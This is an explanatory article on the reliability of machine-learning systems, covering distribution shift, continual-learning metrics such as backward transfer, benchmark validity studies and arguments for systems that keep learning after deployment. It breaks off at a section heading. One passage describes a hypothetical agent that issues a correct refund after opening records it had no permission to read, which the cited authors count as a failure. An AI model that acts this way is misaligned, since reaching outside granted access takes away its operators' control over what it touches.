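# Benchmark performance, continual learning and the reliability of learned systems in changing environments

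## What reliability means when the environment changes

Machine learning produces systems whose behaviour comes from examples and feedback rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals and carmakers use these learned systems, and software agents that run on language models now carry out whole tasks for users. Researchers use benchmarks to compare learned systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and data with rules for scoring the results.

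Roads close, diseases spread and spammers change their wording, so a system that did well on last year's test can do badly on this year's cases. One response is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as new data or tasks arrive. Continual learning has its own benchmarks, and people disagree about how far a good score on them justifies relying on a system. Some expect better scores to bring more reliable systems. Others would let systems adapt while in use, and still others want to know when and why a system fails before anyone depends on it. Much of this disagreement is about what "reliable" means.

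### Reliability and accuracy

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job under stated conditions for a stated period. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering reference, requires a reliability claim to specify the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and a time scale, which may be measured in hours, miles or landings. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines R(t1, t2) as the probability of performing as required from time t1 to time t2 under "given conditions", which include stress levels, the surroundings and maintenance.

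Accuracy is a simpler quantity, the share of test cases that a system gets right. Developers usually report held-out performance, the score on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. To avoid such failures, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

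Even a realistic accuracy figure does not specify the period over which a system must work reliably. Suppose a system gets 99% of cases right and its errors are independent. The probability that it handles 100 cases in a row without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Whether that is good enough depends on the job and on how serious an error would be.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents can each succeed in 80% of attempts at ten tasks, one by solving the same eight every time and the other by solving each task in four attempts out of five. A user of the consistent agent can learn which two tasks to give to a person, but a user of the erratic one can't predict which attempts will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times, taking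 the share p of runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The consistent agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.36.

They combined this measure with others, such as robustness to reworded instructions and how closely an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of general assistant tasks and a simulation of customer service. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially. The combined reliability score rose moderately on customer service and barely on the assistant tasks, though stated confidence became noticeably more trustworthy and the newest models broke fewer rules. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for judging a whole industry, and the combined score is an index with weights that Rabanser and colleagues chose, so it isn't a probability in the engineers' sense. The results do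 show that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates.

An agent's "intended job" also has to be defined carefully. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count an unacceptable process as a failure even when the result is right. By their definition, an agent fails if it issues the correct refund after reading records it had no permission to open, but succeeds if it notices that it lacks the evidence for an answer and passes the case to a person. Under accuracy scoring, the first case would often count as a success and the second as a failure.

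The phrase "under stated conditions" matters in practice. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. The ban applied only to freeways. The department had to decide where the cars could drive, so a single reliability figure across all roads would have been of little use.

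### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Environment and Distribution Shift* follows the usual classification, which divides shifts into three kinds according to what changes. Here, x is the input and y is the right answer.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may have to do the same with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks different from the photographs in the training set. In symbols, P(x) changes, but P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not.

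In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the distribution of features within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, the illness causes the same cough as before, but more of the people who cough have it. The best guess from the same symptoms therefore changes too, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of medical imaging, points out. A symptom checker that still assumes the old frequencies will miss cases.

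In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so a program that learned the right word in one region is wrong in another. In a more serious case, a US hospital used an algorithm to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but COVID-19 changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm, according to the review *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

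Some shifts are much easier to detect than others. A monitor can distinguish a stream of cartoons from a stream of photographs without knowing any of the correct labels. Concept shift, however, can change the correct labels while leaving the inputs exactly as they were. The textbook chapter gives an extreme case in which every cat is relabeled a dog and every dog a cat. The pictures stay the same, so no monitor could detect the change from the pictures alone. No system can therefore be robust to every possible shift, and any claim of robustness depends on an assumption about which shifts will occur.

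Deploying a system can itself cause a shift. If a bank grants loans to applicants in smart shoes because people who wore them were once more likely to repay, applicants will buy smart shoes without becoming more able to repay.

A change in the mix of cases can by itself reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose cases are either ordinary or unusual. Model A errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, while Model B errs on 2% of both. If u is the share of unusual cases, A's overall error is (1 − u) × 1% + u × 40%, and B's is always 2%. A therefore has the lower error when u is below about 2.6%, and B has the lower error when u is above that.

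| Share of unusual cases | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39% | 2% |
| 30% | 12.7% | 2% |

On a test with 1% unusual cases, A makes fewer errors than B. In an environment with 30%, A makes more than six times as many errors as B, although neither model has changed. Their error rates are equal when u is 1/39, about 2.6%, so a small increase in the share of unusual cases would reverse the ranking. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

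Model A is still the better choice for an operator who can rely on unusual cases staying at 1% and for whom all errors are equally serious. To know this, the operator needs the error rate for each group and an estimate of u, and an average score provides neither. A tester can calculate the group rates from the test results only if they know in advance which cases to count as unusual. Another difficulty is underspecification, where one training procedure can produce many models with equal held-out performance that behave differently in use.

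### Continual learning and forgetting

A system that keeps learning might change with its environment. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which this can happen. Within a session, a chat assistant can use a correction from earlier in the conversation, but it loses the correction when the session ends. With an external store, the system saves notes, documents or reusable skills that it can consult in later sessions, while the model itself stays the same. At the deepest level, learning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. One product can combine all three.

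The levels matter because a user can see that a system has improved without knowing what would undo the improvement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, suggests checking this directly by clearing the context, deleting the stored records or restoring the old weights, and seeing which makes the gain disappear.

For most of its history, continual learning research studied only how a model's weights changed during training before release. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe how work on language models has since spread to memories, skill libraries and learning during use. External storage is easy to mistake for learning, because a system may hold an accurate record and retrieve it on request without acting any better. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for behavioural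 evidence of learning. Improved behaviour should persist despite delay and interference, adapt when the environment changes, and carry over to tasks other than the remembered ones.

The classic obstacle to learning by updating a network's weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new material. Old and new tasks share the same weights, so a change that helps with a new task can worsen performance on old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, demonstrate this with 20 tasks made from images of handwritten digits, rotating the digits in each task by a fixed angle. A small network reached 89% accuracy when trained on all the tasks mixed together, with five passes through the data, but only 43% when trained on the tasks one after another, again with five passes.

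Methods for reducing forgetting include replaying stored examples from old tasks, penalising changes to weights that are important for old tasks, and giving new tasks separate parts of the network. All of them face a trade-off between stability and plasticity, because a network that resists change retains what it has learned but learns new things badly.

Large language models also forget. Hou and colleagues review experiments in which training on a sequence of new tasks weakened general ability, instruction following and safety training. They also report work that found part of the measured loss to be recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had become less well fitted to the form of the old task. A lower score therefore does not by itself show how much the model has lost.

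### How researchers score continual learning

The standard scoring starts from a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced. A system learns tasks 1 to T in order. After each stage, the experimenter tests it on every task, including those still to come. R(i,j) is the performance on task j after stage i. The table is still in use. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026), for example, reports training a language model on four successive blocks of examples of calls to outside software, with a test on all four blocks after each one. Here is a table for three tasks, with invented numbers:

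| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After stage 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| After stage 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.92) / 3, or about 0.81.

Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks from when the system learned each one to the end of the sequence. Performance fell from 0.90 to 0.70 on task 1 and from 0.88 to 0.80 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.14. The negative value means that later learning lowered performance on earlier tasks on average.

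*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting on a task as the drop from its best earlier score to its final score. Task 1 peaked at 0.94 after stage 2 and ended at 0.70, so its forgetting is 0.24. Forgetting on task 2 is 0.08, which makes the average 0.16. This differs from backward transfer because learning task 2 first improved the score on task 1. Backward transfer compares only the score just after a task is learned with the final score, so it leaves out that rise and the part of the later fall that cancelled it.

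Two other measures concern new tasks. Forward transfer is how much earlier learning raises a system's score on a task before it trains on that task, compared with an untrained network. If an untrained network would score 0.10 on each task here, forward transfer is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. Chaudhry and colleagues add intransigence, which is how far a system's score on a newly learned task falls below that of a reference model trained on all the data at once.

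None of these numbers is enough on its own. In the experiment with rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tried a separate small network for each task. With one pass through the data, these networks had an average accuracy of only 56%, despite a seemingly perfect backward transfer of zero. Their own method, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them, reached 86% with a backward transfer of +0.05.

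Papers also define the same terms differently. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which tests learning on real-world images, defines "accuracy" as the mean of the entries on and below the diagonal, and "backward transfer" as the mean of the entries below the diagonal, with no subtraction. For the table above, CLEAR's backward transfer is 0.81, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's is −0.14. Anyone who compares figures from two papers has to check the formulas.

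### From a benchmark score to a claim about use

The disputed inference is that a system will be reliable in a given environment because it uses a method that scores better on a continual learning benchmark. This moves from a method's result on a test to a conclusion about a particular system in a particular place over a period of time. The inference holds only if the test represents the changes that will occur, the score measures the failures that matter, the method is compared with the version in service, and the system stays as it was when tested.

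How well a test represents future changes depends partly on how benchmark designers divide a stream of data into tasks and order them, choices that have little to do with the world. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another network that they altered gradually. When they divided the same gradual change into finer tasks, with the same total computation, the learner retained different parts of the change. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of forgetting. This was a toy set-up with a plain learning method, so it can't show how large the effect is on standard benchmarks, but it is enough reason to treat a forgetting score as a property of the method and the test together.

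Most benchmarks also assume that old material never returns once its task is over. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, say this is rarely true in real settings. Where conditions recur, as seasons do, a system gets chances to relearn that it doesn't get in the benchmark, so the test may be harder than real use. The test is too easy when it leaves out a kind of change that occurs in the real environment.

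The score must also measure the failures that matter to users. A simple average gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. Average accuracy also describes the system only at the end of the sequence, so it leaves out the errors that affect users while a deployed system is still learning. Lesort and colleagues distinguish this final performance from cumulative performance, which includes those earlier errors, and consider cumulative performance the better measure for systems that learn during deployment.

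Research papers compare a new method with other methods, but an operator must decide whether to replace the deployed version, the one now in service. Suppose the deployed version is the system after stage 2 in the table above, and the proposed update is the system after stage 3. Average accuracy over the three tasks rises from 0.71 to 0.81. But if 80% of the operator's cases belong to task 1, 15% to task 2 and 5% to task 3, the share of cases the system gets right falls from 90% to 73%. The method used for the update may still have scored higher than every other method on the benchmark.

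The last requirement is that the system stays as it was when tested. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and that every update a system makes to itself and keeps should count as a new version that needs fresh checks. A continual learner is designed to change. Its benchmark score describes it at the end of one sequence of tasks, but it keeps learning from a different sequence once it is in use. Two copies with the same score can come to behave differently as their users give them different work, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, as well as its state at release.

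## The view that better benchmark scores bring more reliable systems

Defenders of benchmarks argue that competition on shared tests has made systems steadily better, and that a system which does better on the test usually does better in new conditions too. They don't treat a test score as a guarantee, and they want to replace tests that turn out to be poor with better ones.

### Competition on shared tests

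*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, and from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, sets out the case for benchmarks. To run a benchmark, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let everyone train models however they like, and rank the models on the test set. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was central to the advances in image recognition during the 2010s. Hardt argues that if this progress was real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked, though he accepts most of the usual complaints about them, including that developers game them and that results often fail to transfer to the real world.

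Shared tests also make false claims easier to catch. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that other researchers can quickly confirm or refute an AI result because they can copy the code, data and models that make up the experiment. Nguyen adds that this kind of checking is less dependable than it looks, because a new implementation of the same algorithm can perform quite differently.

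The obvious danger with benchmarks is that researchers overuse the test sets. Statisticians would keep a test set hidden, but machine learning researchers put theirs online and tuned models against them for years. Scores could then have kept rising because the models suited those test images, even if they did no better on others.

### The rebuilt ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by recreating the ImageNet test set. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both sets.

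| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, mostly 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The models' ranking by accuracy barely changed.

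The results are also evidence against the concern that later models' gains came from overuse of the old test. Their lead over earlier models grew slightly on the new images, whereas it would have shrunk if they had only adapted to the old ones. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test and by 28.2 on the new one. Across all the models, accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old test, minus 20.2 points. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a milder kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

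Most of the drop probably came from the choice of images. The researchers recorded the share of workers who picked each candidate photograph as an example of its class. When they built a test from the photographs picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they instead matched the original test's picking rates, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. The labels were correct in both new tests. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in that matching. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of their initial 11.7-point drop unexplained. A detail of data cleaning can therefore change measured accuracy by ten points or more, but the ranking held on every version of the new test.

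### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under larger changes than a rebuilt test. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. They scored each model on held-out data from its training source and on shifted data, such as images with artificial fog, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

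The models fell close to a straight line when their two scores were plotted against each other, provided that both axes used the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the area under the curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the top of the range, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

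The line fit the results very closely in many cases. R², the share of variation the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite models, even though the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.88 for models that were first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

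Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line has slope 1 and sits half a unit below the diagonal. A model with 84.1% accuracy on held-out data has a probit of 1, so its expected probit under the shift is 0.5, or 69.1% accuracy. A model with 97.7% accuracy drops from a probit of 2 to 1.5, or 93.3% accuracy. The weaker model loses 15 points and the stronger one about 4. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. Someone choosing a model for conditions like these could therefore take the one with the best held-out score.

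The line also provides a baseline for claims about robustness. Rohan Taori and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is how much better a model does under the shift than the line predicts from its held-out score. In the example, a model with 84.1% on held-out data and 75% on shifted data has an effective robustness of about 6 points. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which many techniques promoted as robustness improvements, such as training on deliberately distorted images, did no better than ordinary training on several natural shifts. Training first on a larger and more varied dataset sometimes raised models above the line.

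High effective robustness isn't always good, though. If the 97.7% model answered at random half the time on a ten-class task, it would score about 54% on held-out data and 52% on shifted data. The line predicts only 34% under the shift, so the altered model would have about 17 points of effective robustness despite scoring far worse than the original on both tests. Miller and colleagues therefore want papers to report both accuracies.

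Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why classifiers' accuracies on two tests fall along a line, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a probit back to a probability. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's overall accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test is then a linear function of skill. Because the same single skill applies to both tests, accuracy on one is also a linear function of accuracy on the other. Raising the average difficulty μ lowers every classifier's accuracy but doesn't change their ranking.

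### Rankings of methods and rankings of trained models

The evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained once and then applied to new data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked instead whether the same inventions would have done best on a completely different benchmark. They built a dataset with ImageNet's dimensions, 1,000 classes of 1,000 images, that differed in almost everything else. Its classes don't overlap with ImageNet's, its pictures come from a noisy web crawl, and no person checked the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, each with the same tuning budget. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

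This is good evidence that ImageNet helped researchers find better ways to build image classifiers. It is weaker evidence that any one classifier can be relied on, because every design could be retrained on the new data. A hospital that buys a finished model usually doesn't retrain it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt tried to recreate ImageNet by selecting images by their captions alone, and found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse even on this dataset.

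### Where the correlation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from breast cancer patients at a hospital that contributed no training data. Laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This spread, an example of underspecification, remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

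The relation was also loose, with an R² of 0.44, when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images independently at each pixel. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, so the difference in correlations may explain this exception.

They had expected this from a mathematical model. Suppose that two classes form two round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves μ a distance β in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

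|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

The left side is the distance from a line of slope α/γ, and the bound shrinks as d grows. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so shifting the data along it does little harm. The guarantee requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, because an adversary who knows the classifier can shift the data in the direction it relies on. The linear relationship can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size, as the pixel-by-pixel noise did.

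Models with better held-out scores sometimes perform worse under the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relation in several real datasets, though it had previously seemed a theoretical worst case. They explain that earlier studies could have missed it because researchers commonly use held-out scores to choose which models to study. Where the relation is inverse, this excludes the models that perform best under the shift.

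In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that the reversal can occur when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs contain nuisance features, which are details with no bearing on the right answer. A model can fit the mislabelled examples by giving weight to these features. This does little harm while the features stay as they were in training, but it causes errors once they change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under such a shift. These conditions are not unusual, since mislabelled examples are common in large datasets.

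A correlation can also hold over pooled data but fail for a group within it. If each newer model gets slightly more of the common cases right and far fewer of the rare ones, a plot of the models can slope upward for the pooled data and downward for the rare cases.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) contains an artificial example with coloured handwritten digits. Colour is a good guide to the answer in two of the three sets of images, but is misleading in the third. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two sets and poor accuracy on the third. The satellite result shows that accuracy on the worst group can follow the line too, but researchers know this only because they scored the regions separately.

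### Language models

By 2025 and 2026 the regularity held in a narrower form than in 2021. *Accuracy on the Line* compared models that had mostly learned from the same data. Language model developers each train on their own, often secret, mixture, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites evidence that rankings are stable only when models share their training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe one reason, which is that developers increasingly include training material that resembles popular test tasks. This isn't cheating, since they leave out the actual test questions, but it means one model can outscore another just because it was better prepared for the test.

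Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how well 24 benchmarks agreed in ranking 61 models. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair in four, ignoring ties. Benchmarks of similar skills agreed little better, with 0.55 for the two mathematics tests. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing, the average rose to 0.76, or disagreement about roughly one pair in eight, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a method that needs no separate training data.

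These results suggest that something like the single skill in Recht and colleagues' model exists for language models too, once the models are equally prepared. But the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the results measure what a model could do after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues still recommend direct testing for judging a model that people will use as it is, and the rankings disagree under direct testing.

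Benchmark scores still fall sharply on unfamiliar material. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models that answer questions about images, and all ten did significantly worse on the hardest unfamiliar images than on familiar kinds. One open-source model fell from 85% right to 40%, on questions where guessing would get 50% right.

### Better benchmarks

Defenders attribute such failures to fixable faults in particular tests. ImageNet, for example, became less useful as a test as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels and on a corrected set. The two scores rose together among weaker models but were less closely related among the strongest, and several models matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did.

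Whether a benchmark ranking reflects model quality depends on the contest's rules as well as its data. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical study of developers who compete for rank, proves that current language model benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same tuning before the test produces a single equilibrium, in which the ranking reflects underlying quality.

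Continual learning now has a redesigned benchmark of its own. A strong model can score well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything along the way, so a high score doesn't show that experience helped. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set out to separate the two. They admit a task only if it meets three criteria:

- Headroom: systems start well below the best possible score, and general training can't supply what they lack.
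- Shared hidden structure: the problems in a task have something in common that nobody tells the system but that it can work out.
- Feedback: earlier problems produce information, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones.

Two or three specialists in each field then check that the task is realistic and that experience should help. The six tasks cover work in an unfamiliar codebase, database queries, disease outbreaks, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under cryptic table names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

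The main measure is gain, the reward a system earns with its accumulated experience minus the reward it earns when it starts each problem without that experience. Dividing gain by the largest possible improvement puts the tasks on one scale. A system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in several arrangements. The simplest keeps the full history of earlier problems in the model's context. Others let the model edit a notepad, or use dedicated memory software (Mem0 and ACE), or run the model inside a coding agent (Claude Code and Codex). Three of the models allow a comparison across arrangements:

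| Model | Arrangement | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
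| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory. With GPT-5.4, both ACE and the notepad did worse than plain history, and so did the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better, and Mem0 matched plain history on gain for the same model and price. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that they were wrong. On the outbreak task, no system learned much. With GPT-5.4 and full history, almost all the gain came from repeated practice under one set of conditions, and very little remained on the first problem after those conditions changed.

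Defenders of benchmarks see this as the method working as it should. The test showed that an expensive memory product added little, and it gave developers a specific weakness to fix. The test is still limited, because its sequences contain only tens of problems and the researchers tested no system that learns by changing its weights.

### The assumption about future shifts

Anyone who argues that better scores bring more reliable systems has to assume that future shifts will resemble those on which researchers measured the correlation. Miller and colleagues write that someone who sees a linear trend on one shift can reasonably expect it on similar shifts, but they acknowledge that they have no general way to tell beforehand which shifts are similar enough. For example, fog and random pixel noise are both simple changes to an image, but only fog produced a tight linear trend.

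An operator can check whether held-out scores predict performance in a new setting by running several models on labelled examples from it. If the models' scores in the two settings fall on a line, held-out scores are a sound way to choose among those models for the new setting. This check works for a second hospital that already exists, but not for a disease or road layout that nobody has encountered yet. It also works badly against spammers and fraudsters, who look for whatever a filter relies on and so violate the independence assumption in the mathematical model.

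The correlation also comes mainly from models that trained on the same source and then stopped learning. Systems that keep learning from different users soon have different training histories, and unequal preparation was enough to change the rankings of language models.

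## The view that a deployed system should keep learning

A model that stops learning when it is released can't adapt as the world changes, so some researchers conclude that it should keep learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make this case for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. Most such systems train in advance and then run with a fixed policy until their performance falls so far that someone retrains them. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix" and argue that it wastes information, because many systems still receive feedback after release. For example, a recommendation service can record what people click, and a coding assistant can record which suggestions they accept.

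### The big world argument

The argument starts from the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, which holds that the real world is always more complex than any system acting in it can represent. So no policy available to the system is best in every situation. Exceptions include a checkers program that has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn. Behdin and colleagues argue that the best learner never stops searching, but they restrict this claim to what they call measurable deployment, where a system is too limited to find an optimal policy but still gets a reliable reward signal.

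Limited capacity wouldn't be enough to show this. A straight line can't match a curved relation exactly, but if the data always come from the same source, one line fits best, and a learner that has found it can stop. The argument depends much more on change, and Behdin and colleagues name four sources of it:

- The system's own actions. A service that keeps recommending one kind of video changes what its users like.
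- Outside dynamics, such as seasons, ageing hardware and shifting markets.
- Evolving goals. A company or regulator can change what counts as good behaviour while everything else stays the same.
- Novelty, meaning sequences of events that no finite training phase included. Some of these are rare disasters that a system may treat as impossible.

They also cite a 2007 result by Sutton and colleagues in which a learner that kept adjusting did better than one that settled on a fixed solution. Continued adjustment helped even though the environment was fixed, because the learner couldn't observe everything that mattered.

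The strength of this conclusion depends on how "continual" is defined. Behdin and colleagues follow David Abel and colleagues, who call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Whether a problem meets this definition depends on the available policies and learning methods, so switching to a different model can mean that a problem is no longer continual. Behdin and colleagues also allow that a system may count as having stopped learning if it stays close enough to one policy. An operator who needs only adequate performance may therefore not have a continual problem, even though a competitor who wants the best possible performance does.

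Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a learner that must swing a simulated pendulum upright while the pendulum's joint slowly rusts. They ran one learner for 250,000 steps, froze copies of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updates. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one the copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learner kept up. The pattern held over 30 runs, but the researchers built the rust into the simulation and note that more tuning might narrow the gap.

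One objection to continual learning is that it is less safe, because testers can examine a fixed policy at length and list its failures before release, but can't do this for a policy the system has yet to learn. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safer, since in a changing world it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both are risky. This is a good reply to the claim that freezing a system makes it safe, but it doesn't show that a learner is safer, because an operator can also monitor a frozen policy, restrict where it works and replace it on a schedule. Behdin and colleagues themselves want every continual learner to have live monitoring and a fallback policy in case it behaves unexpectedly.

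### How frozen models decay

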